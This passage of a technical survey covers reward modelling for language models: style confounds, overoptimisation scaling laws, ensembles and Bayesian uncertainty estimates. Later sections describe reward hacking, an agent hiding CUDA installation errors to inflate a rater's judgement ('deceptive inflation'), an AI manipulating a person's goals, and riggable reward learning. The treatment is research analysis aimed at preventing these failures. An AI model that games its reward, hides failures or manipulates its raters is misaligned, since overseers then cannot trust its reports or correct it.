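In the length test, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred maths solutions by length and averaged the scores in each group. CausalRM's averages hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other reward models gave long solutions clearly lower scores. The test measured a correlation and did not vary the length of individual solutions, so part of the pattern could reflect the kinds of problem that need long solutions.

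In the other test, Yang and colleagues planted a misleading feature by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to have it. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the same kind of model trained on clean data.

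| Reward model | Familiar datasets | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −11.4 points | −5.8 points |
| GoalRM | −8.9 points | −3.8 points |
| InfoRM | −4.0 points | −2.5 points |
| CausalRM | −1.7 points | −1.1 points |

The result is impressive, but the stated theory doesn't fully explain it. Nothing in the altered data marks the phrase as irrelevant. If the phrase is independent of quality, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives it a bonus of about 2.8 points, and a network that ignores it fits the training data worse. The second predictor strips the part that the reward ignores of anything that predicts preferences. If anything, this should push the phrase into the causal part, which the reward uses. The limit on information in the causal part may explain much of the result. InfoRM has a similar limit without the split, and it also did well.

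A reward model can be unaffected by one planted phrase and still be unsafe to optimise. A maths policy trained with InfoRM solved 48.0% of the familiar problems, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning.

### Explicit terms for style in chatbot rankings

The closest explicit counterpart in everyday use is a ranking, not a reward. Chatbot Arena computes its public leaderboard from users' votes with the Bradley–Terry model, giving each chatbot a strength. In 2024, two puzzles about the results, why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than many users' experience suggested, led Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, to add terms for style. In general form, the model is

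$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[q_A - q_B + \sum_k w_k \, (z_{k,A} - z_{k,B})\right]\right)}$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots, $z_{k,A}$ and $z_{k,B}$ measure style feature k in their two responses, and $w_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The features were length and markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. The regression estimates strengths and style effects together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. The adjusted ranking differed from the original, and Li and colleagues concluded that style strongly affected the chatbots' ranks.

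Adjusting for length can change a ranking. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 62% of votes, which implies a lead of 0.49 in strength, and A's responses are typically one unit longer. If the estimate from votes across the whole site is that each unit of length adds 0.6, A's adjusted strength is 0.11 below B's. With responses of equal length, A would be expected to win only 47% of the time.

The calculation depends on each chatbot's responses varying in length. If each chatbot always wrote answers of one length, we could not use the votes to separate its strength from the effect of length, as in the quality-and-length example.

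The model also corrects only for features on its list. A later version, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adds the number of emojis and how positive or negative the tone is. LMArena added these terms only after somebody noticed that newer chatbots were becoming more expressive. The regression doesn't show why people vote for a style. If longer answers win because they explain more, removing the effect of length removes some of the credit they deserve. Arena, as the site is now called, acknowledges this kind of problem with tone, since cheerful answers might also tend to be better.

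The adjusted strengths also cannot be used to train a chatbot directly, because they describe a chatbot's average performance, and reinforcement learning needs a score for each new response.

### An explicit model and a reward network on the same data

Sharma and colleagues came closest to directly comparing an explicit model of human feedback with a learned reward model. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that used a weighted sum of these features, and it predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices. A reward network with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, had scored about 72%.

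On this evidence, an explicit model with a short list of features can predict people's choices about as well as a large network. However, the explicit model also depended on a neural network, GPT-4, for the difficult work of reading the responses and judging their features. The 23 features also came from people who already suspected sycophancy.

Unlike the network's single score, the explicit model showed how individual features related to human choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. In the posterior, the weights for matching beliefs the user had stated and beliefs the user had only implied had a correlation of −0.3. The data did not cleanly separate the two, so Sharma and colleagues reported only their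 combined effect.

They used the regression to study the data and never used it to train a chatbot. The comparison therefore covers only accuracy on familiar responses, which has repeatedly failed to predict how a reward behaves under optimisation. No published experiment seems to have fitted both kinds of model to the same language data and then tested both with controlled edits or trained a policy against each.

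## Experiments on giving language-model reward models a measure of uncertainty

Unlike the posterior that Sharma and colleagues computed, an ordinary reward network's score doesn't show how well the data support it. A score of 2 looks the same whether the training data contained thousands of similar responses or none.

A reward model's predicted preference doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the reward from noise in people's choices. Suppose a network predicts that people will choose response A over response B 50% of the time. The two may be equally good, with thousands of similar comparisons splitting evenly. Or the data may contain no similar comparisons, so that the true reward gap is equally likely to be +3 or −3. People would then choose A either 95% or 5% of the time, which also averages to 50%. The two cases differ in how the prediction for the next person should change after one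 person picks A. It should stay at 50% if the responses are known to be equally good, but rise to 91% if the gap is +3 or −3. The uncertainty that the first person's answer reduces in the second case is epistemic.

If a system could distinguish between having too little information to compare two responses and finding them about equally good, it could avoid the responses it has the least information about, or ask people about them. Researchers needed a way to measure reward hacking before they could test whether this prevents it.

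### How reward hacking grows with optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provided the measurement that most later work uses as its baseline. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. On most of these labels, they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's score under both models.

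They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the starting one. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

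$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d \, (a - b \, d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d \, (a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how fast optimisation helps at the start, and b measures how fast reward hacking reduces the benefit. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples and then falls to 1.16 at 60,000, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

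Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced reward hacking, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from the starting model but not in which direction, worked like stopping early. At any given distance, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

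Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain why the true reward falls in these curves. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward. Each extra point of proxy score then adds half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data, where a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be high.

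Overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much any method could gain from a given number of comparisons, M. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

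$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model brings no further benefit once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97–99% of the variation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the attainable gain by only about 22%.

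The bound applies to any method of learning from the comparisons, so a system can't beat it by keeping a posterior. But the proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, whereas real reward models generalise from one response to others with similar features. A posterior might also help a system get closer to the bound, or avoid the losses beyond the peak.

### Ensembles and the errors their members share

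The most common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models that differ only in their random seeds. The models in such an ensemble should agree where the data determine the answer and, ideally, disagree elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues had used three networks in this way for robots and games. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five on language, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies that mostly had 44 million.

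The experiments compared three ways of combining the five scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Some tests used training data in which 25% of the pairs had the wrong label, to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

With best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and by 70–75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to reward hacking with noisy labels, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking, and adding a small KL penalty (τ = 0.01) eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which left the policy noticeably worse.

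With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold while a policy trained on the average score, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The policy trained on the average evidently drifted towards responses that some of the models overrated.

Taking the lowest score makes sense only if the members use the same scale. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so a reward model can add any constant to its scores for all the responses to a prompt without changing its loss. If one member's scores are all 10 points lower, they will always be the lowest, and the other four members will have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this with a small extra loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

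Eisenstein and colleagues also tested how much the members of an ensemble differ. Coste and colleagues had started every member from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 per task and size. On familiar data, the 25 were about equally accurate. When judging summaries of forum posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more, even about responses that those from other runs scored much lower. An ensemble whose members all share a pretraining run therefore understates the uncertainty.

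Ensembles of reward models chose better summaries when their members came from different pretraining runs. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five. All three figures may be too high, because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. After reinforcement learning, evaluation with a language model that was not trained on those preferences showed more reward hacking than evaluation with this judge.

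Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared errors. In the data for training a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, and the same happened when three of the five members were each used alone. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. If all five members overrate a response, the average and lowest scores are both high and the variance is small, so none of the three rules helps.

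The lists are especially strong evidence against the idea that disagreement shows where reward models are unreliable. Annotators hadn't favoured lists overall, so the data gave little reason to reward them, yet separately pretrained networks extrapolated in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimisation takes the policy.

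Several large reward models also take a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several final layers on one shared network and takes the lowest of their scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model instead. Both methods save computation, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that estimates are likely to have more errors in common when they share more of a network.

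### Uncertainty inside one network

A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. Like Bayesian REX, it keeps the network's features fixed and uses a posterior for the final weights. If the posterior is normal with mean $\bar w$ and covariance matrix Σ, a response with features φ has a reward that is normal too:

$$r \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\bar w \cdot \phi, \; \phi^\top \Sigma \, \phi\right)$$

In the quality-and-length example, where the last layer had two features, the ordinary good response had a variance of 0 and the long, bad one had a variance of 8. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method needs little computation, since it takes one pass through the network and one multiplication by a matrix. With the 8,192 features of a 70-billion-parameter model, Σ has 67 million entries, so finding the variance adds about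 0.1% to the computation for a single token.

But as in the Atari experiments, the posterior is only as good as the features. If the network computes the same features for an accurate answer and a fluent false one, both get the same score and variance.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) introduce InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a vector of features. This vector should predict people's preferences while containing as little other information about the response as possible. When they trained policies against InfoRM, the responses that hacked the reward had vectors far from those of the starting model's responses. They therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with this distance, and prove that doing so is equivalent to a form of cautious optimisation.

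The distance, called the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how the features normally vary together. Suppose quality and length each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. A response one standard deviation above average on both has a squared distance of 1.0. The bad but very long response, with x = −1 and z = 3, has a squared distance of 161, far above the threshold of 9.2 that only 1% of normal responses would exceed. Miao and colleagues also use the share of responses beyond such a threshold to monitor reward hacking during training and decide when to stop.

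Because this penalty doesn't depend on disagreement, it could lower the score of a strange response that every member of an ensemble overrates. It would also penalise a response that was unusual because it was excellent. It probably wouldn't penalise the lists, because 8% of ordinary answers take that form and a single list is therefore not unusual, even if a policy that writes lists half the time is.

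*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bayesian non-negative reward model, or BNRM. A language model turns each response into 1,024 non-negative factors, and the reward is a weighted sum of these factors, with non-negative weights. BNRM keeps a distribution over each response's factors, which represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and another over the weights, which represents epistemic uncertainty. The priors favour values near zero, so most factors should contribute little to any one score. Training maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood minus a small penalty for departing from the priors.

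The table shows accuracy after training a 2-billion-parameter model on 40,000 comparisons. The last three columns are tests unlike the training data.

| Reward model | Familiar data | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 65.2% |
| InfoRM | 71.6% | 83.9% | 71.4% | 71.2% |
| BNRM | 74.2% | 83.6% | 75.2% | 72.5% |

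BNRM's scores also depended less on answer length. On a set of hard pairs in which the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.12 for BNRM. Training an 8-billion-parameter version of BNRM took only slightly longer, at 11.9 hours instead of 11.7.

The evidence from trained chatbots is weaker. Duan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning against BNRM raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 12.2 points for one chatbot and 6.6 for another. Their individual scores give gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points, because the averages they report for both chatbots before training are too low. Nearly all of the 7.5 points came from two tests, one of trivia and one of reading comprehension. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses, and on average preferred the trained chatbot 51% of the time and the same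 chatbot before training 31% of the time. This doesn't show how the trained chatbot would have fared against one trained with a standard reward model.

These comparisons also don't show whether the distributions are useful. Accuracy depends on which response gets the higher score, and BNRM may score responses better simply because its factors are sparse. A direct test of the uncertainty would check whether BNRM is wrong most often about the responses with the widest distributions.

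### Turning uncertainty into a lower reward

Suppose a reward model does supply a distribution p over a response's reward. Reinforcement learning still needs one number. Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious one by imagining an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of τ times the KL divergence between them:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \right\}$$

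To solve this, let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) exp(−r/τ), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out KL(Q‖Q*) and rearranging shows that the quantity in braces equals

$$\tau \, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \tau \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

The adversary controls only the first term, which is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*. The pessimistic reward is therefore

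$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is exp(−μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), and the formula simplifies to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}$$

The pessimistic reward connects the three rules that Coste and colleagues tested. As τ grows, the adversary can change less and the pessimistic reward approaches the ensemble's average score. As τ shrinks to zero, it approaches the ensemble's lowest score. When the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus 1/(2τ) times the variance, which is the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance.

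If eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1, the mean score is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| τ | Weight the adversary puts on the two low scores | Exact pessimistic reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | −0.84 | −6.6 |

The two formulas agree at τ = 10. At τ = 1, the normal formula is not cautious enough because it misses the cluster of low scores. At τ = 0.1, it gives −6.6, far below any score in the ensemble, because a normal distribution with this variance extends well below −1 and a powerful adversary exploits that tail.

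Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula as a default for small ensembles, since the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. But τ can be very small in training. At τ = 0.01, which worked well for Coste and colleagues, the formula multiplies the variance by 50, whereas they used a multiplier of 0.1 in one of their reinforcement-learning comparisons. Hahami and colleagues' derivation explains how the rules are related, but a developer still has to decide how cautious to be. They set the adversary's penalty equal to the KL weight for simplicity and say that the two need not match.

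A Bayesian approach doesn't settle that decision. Maximising expected reward under the posterior gives the example response a reward of 1.4, the mean of its ten scores. Hahami and colleagues also show that a common way of treating reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference leads to the reward τ log E[exp(r/τ)], which raises the scores of uncertain responses. At τ = 1, the example response gets 1.79. The same ten scores can therefore produce a reward of 0.43, 1.4 or 1.79, depending on the attitude to risk a developer builds in.

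### When annotators want different things

Annotators can also disagree because they want different things, and more data from the same people won't change that. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's identity, their mood, or the instructions they received.

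They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users value information about the grant at 0, the other 20% value it at 20, and everyone values essay advice at 1. The grant information is then worth 4 on average, and the essay advice 1. But essay advice wins 80% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it 1.39 points higher.

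Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training behaves this way in general. With unlimited data covering all pairs equally, it ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. The Borda count is an old voting rule that does not measure how much anyone gains or loses.

It also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose 60% of annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other 40% rank them B, A, C, D. If everyone is honest, A wins 87% of its comparisons and B wins 80%. If the minority pretend to like A least, A's share falls to 60% while B's stays at 80%, so B comes first.

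Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the network to output a distribution of scores for each response. The predicted chance that one response beats another is the chance that a score drawn from the first response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. The comparisons can reveal such a distribution even without the annotators' names. In the college example, the grant information would win about 20% of its comparisons against any response that everyone values between 0 and 20. A single score can't produce the same win rate against all these responses, but a distribution with 20% of its weight far above the rest can.

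Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on preferences collected under two sets of instructions. Some raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and others had chosen the response that better resisted a harmful request. Although the comparisons were not labeled by group, the method detected this hidden context and showed greater uncertainty where the two goals conflicted. Ranking responses by a cautious score instead of the mean greatly reduced how often the reward model favored a response in which a trick prompt had led the chatbot to comply with a harmful request.

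An ensemble wouldn't have shown this, because disagreement between its networks indicates a shortage of data. Networks trained on the same pooled answers would all learn that 80% of users prefer essay advice, and with more data they would agree more closely, even though the disagreement between annotators indicates that no single score suits everyone.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives a reward less weight when an ensemble disagrees about the value of an action or when simulated annotators disagree about its reward. In gridworlds, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. Singha explicitly assumes that the expected error in the reward is never larger than some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement.

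### A bias that every annotator shares

That assumption fails if all the annotators make the same mistake. Suppose two answers are equally good, but every annotator has a slight preference for length and picks the longer one 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry estimate of the reward gap is 0.49, though the true gap is 0. The posterior's standard deviation falls from about 0.21 after 100 comparisons to 0.02 after 10,000, which puts the true gap 24 standard deviations from the estimate.

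The longer answer's pessimistic reward then rises with more comparisons, which is the wrong direction. If the shorter answer has a known score of 0 and τ is 0.1, the reward rises from 0.28 after 100 comparisons to 0.49 after 10,000. Collecting more of the same feedback therefore removes the only protection that pessimism provided. Annotator disagreement doesn't help either, because all the annotators have the same bias and their remaining differences look like ordinary noise.

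This is the confident error that a wrong likelihood produces, as with Alice and her unfinished task. Last-layer methods, BNRM and ensembles of Bradley–Terry reward models all infer weights from the answers by assuming that people choose according to what they value, following the Bradley–Terry formula. None of them assigns any probability to the formula being wrong. Distributional preference learning relaxes the formula by letting rewards vary between contexts, but it still treats each answer as evidence of what somebody wants.

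Experiments with a gold model can't reveal a gap between the labels and what people really want, because the gold model both produces the labels and defines the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, which measures only the gap between the reward model and the labels. Coste and colleagues included mislabelled pairs in their tests, but these were random errors, which more data can average out.

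Adding a possible bias to the likelihood, as in the Alice example, keeps the uncertainty from vanishing. Suppose annotators respond to the true gap plus an unknown bias, and both have normal priors, with standard deviations of 1 for the true gap and 0.5 for the bias. Even with unlimited comparisons, the posterior for the true gap has mean 0.39 and standard deviation 0.45. At τ = 0.1, the longer answer's pessimistic reward is −0.61, so a cautious system no longer chooses it. The extra term works equally well with a neural network or a short list of features, but the uncertainty would be just as large if the longer answer really were better.

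## Arguments and proofs about systems that influence the feedback they learn from

In the examples so far, errors in the feedback came from biases the raters already had. A system that learns from feedback can also cause errors in it by changing what people see, believe or want.

This is different from exploiting an error in a fixed reward model. When the robot arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments folded up and spun, the network gave it a high score, but anyone watching would have given it a low one. If a coding assistant hides its failures, the people who check its work give it the high score themselves. Another round of comparisons then reinforces the reward model's high scores for hiding failures. Changes in what people want are harder still to classify, because people's approval may then be sincere and well informed.

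### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, keep the Boltzmann model but let the rater judge each output by what they believe happened. Let G(s) be the total reward of a sequence of events s, and let B(s | o) be the probability that the rater gives to s after observing o. The observation then looks worth

$$\bar G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o) \, G(s)$$

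and the rater compares two observations by the Bradley–Terry model, with these expected rewards in place of the true ones. Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything. With unlimited data it learns how good the work looks, and the policy then maximises that.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers on a computer and may then try to install CUDA, software for computing on Nvidia's chips. The rater sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more. After a hidden failure, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers, so the rater has to guess which happened.

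The table shows the calculations for two cases that Lang and colleagues simulated. In case 1, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and a rater who sees the ambiguous log assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure. In case 2, these figures are 10% and 90%.

| What the agent does | True value, case 1 | Apparent value, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Apparent value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
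| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the agent should show errors, but it learns during training to hide them. A hidden failure is worth −5 in total but looks worth −2 to the rater, who thinks the agent may have stopped early. The agent no longer benefits from hiding errors once the rater's suspicion exceeds 83%.

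In case 2, the rater is that suspicious, but CUDA installs so rarely that the agent should stop after installing the drivers. If it does stop, the rater suspects it of hiding a failed CUDA installation. Training therefore produces an agent that attempts the installation even though it will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the rater than a suspected hidden one.

Lang and colleagues call the failure in case 1 deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates the learned policy's work by more, on average, than it overestimates the best policy's, and the learned policy looks better overall. They call case 2 overjustification. The rater underestimates the learned policy's work by less than it underestimates the best policy's, but the learned policy earns less true reward. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole meeting with their supervisor detailing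 last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

At least one of these failures provably occurs whenever the policies that look best are not the best ones, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This difference is larger for the learned policy than for the best policy, because the learned policy looks better but is worse. The learned policy must therefore have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation, or both. The same result covers direct preference optimisation.

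A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could build them into the training loss. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. Ordinary training chose the wrong policy in all four, while training with the correct beliefs chose the right one in three. The learner was still a reward model fitted to comparisons and still used a single best guess, so the improvement came entirely from a better model of the rater.

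The remaining failure was case 1. When CUDA installs successfully, there are no errors to suppress, so the log is the same whether or not the agent was suppressing them. The feedback therefore determines only the average of the rewards for success with error messages on and success with them off, weighted by the rater's beliefs about which happened. If the rater thinks both equally likely, rewards of 10 and 10 fit the feedback exactly as well as 0 with messages on and 20 with them off. Under the second pair, hiding errors is worth 8 and showing them is worth −1.5.

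Knowing the rater's beliefs still leaves the reward ambiguous whenever some change to the reward would alter the true value of events without altering the expected value of anything the rater might see. More feedback of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity, but it doesn't always arise. In a similar example with NumPy, a Python library that installs silently by default, a learner can infer the value of stopping early from the other logs, and use that to work out the value of a silent success. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. This result is more reassuring than the misspecification theorems about discount factors.

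### Modelling what raters believe

Nobody can write down a rater's probability for every sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs by features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. Let λ_k be the degree to which an output really has feature k, ε_k the degree to which the rater believes it does, and w_k how much the rater values it. Then

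$$\text{true value} = \sum_k w_k \lambda_k \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_k w_k \varepsilon_k$$

In their example, a rater scores several pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. If the rater misses every vulnerability, the ratings contain no information about how much weight to give vulnerabilities, and a reward function that favours them fits the ratings perfectly.

Adding one piece of code with a vulnerability that the rater notices solves the problem. Suppose the rater gives 2 points to valid code that seems safe and −8 to valid code with an obvious vulnerability. The weight on vulnerabilities must then be −10, so the code with the unnoticed vulnerability is worth −8, even if the rater never corrects the 2 they gave it.

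Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible output, written as a list of numbers, are a weighted sum of the lists that the rater believed in while rating. Prior knowledge that restricts the possible rewards can also remove some ambiguity that the data can't. In a small grid that the rater sees only from below, some ambiguity remains if every reward function is possible, but none remains if the learner assumes that the rater cares only about pressing things and doesn't care which way round the scene is.

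The learner needs a model that covers the true one, but it doesn't need the exact list of features in the rater's head. A model covers the true one if, for any weights the rater might have, some weights in the model reproduce both the true values and the ratings. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a large language model, since a weighted sum of them can often recover a human concept. A second version of the language model, prompted or trained to judge as the rater would, could supply the rater's beliefs.

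This is still a proposal, and Lang and Forré call imitating the rater's beliefs its most speculative part. Their main theorems also assume that raters give numerical scores. In the vulnerability example, the learner has to know both that the code was unsafe and that the rater missed it. A language model good enough to know this might help more by pointing out the vulnerability to the rater.

### Assistance games and the incentive to deceive

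The agent in the CUDA example hides errors because its reward depends on how its work looks. In an assistance game, the machine's payoff is instead the person's true reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The machine never observes this reward.

In case 1, such a machine would receive 3.5 on average for showing errors and 3 for hiding them, whatever the rater believed. Fooling the rater doesn't raise its payoff, and it makes the rater's later actions less informative and useful. The machine might still mislead someone for that person's benefit, such as to keep a birthday party secret, but not to earn a better rating.

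However, a designer cannot give a machine a reward that nobody has written down. In practice the machine maximises its own estimate of the reward, using a prior and an observation model that the designer supplied. The guarantee against deception is only as good as that prior and observation model.

Stuart Armstrong objects in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* that assistance games (also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL) assume that people know their own values and act on them rationally, perhaps with some noise. A machine might be able to change the goal a person pursues, for example by drugging them or feeding them propaganda. If it had a good model of manipulation, it would discount what the person does afterwards. But if its model treats all behaviour as rational, it may infer that the person wanted one thing if manipulated and another if not. It can then manipulate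 the person whenever the new goal is easier to satisfy, because under its model this still satisfies the person's values.

### Learning processes that a system can't steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what would rule out such steering when a system learns its reward while acting on it. Its running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if the parent said "banker", and becoming a doctor earns 1 if the parent said "doctor".

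A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, and the system's actions merely reveal those facts. Formally, some fixed rule P(R | μ) must give the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, and what the system learns from a history h must be the average of that rule over the environments it still considers possible:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu) \, P(\mu \mid h)$$

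Unriggability is a weaker condition, which requires only that no policy can change the expected reward function. The child example can fall into any of three categories, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Can the child shift the average outcome? | Can the child's choice of parent change the answer? | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, though the child doesn't know what | No | No | Uninfluenceable |
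| Whatever two separate coin flips decide | No | Yes | Unriggable but influenceable |
| "Banker" (mother) and "doctor" (father), as the child knows | Yes | Yes | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask, and will accept a guaranteed loss to do so. If asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process leads to guaranteed losses of this kind under some relabelling of its reward functions, and that an unriggable process never does.

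A program can still exploit an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, the reward is equally likely to be for White or Black to win, so nothing is rigged on average. But the program will always choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

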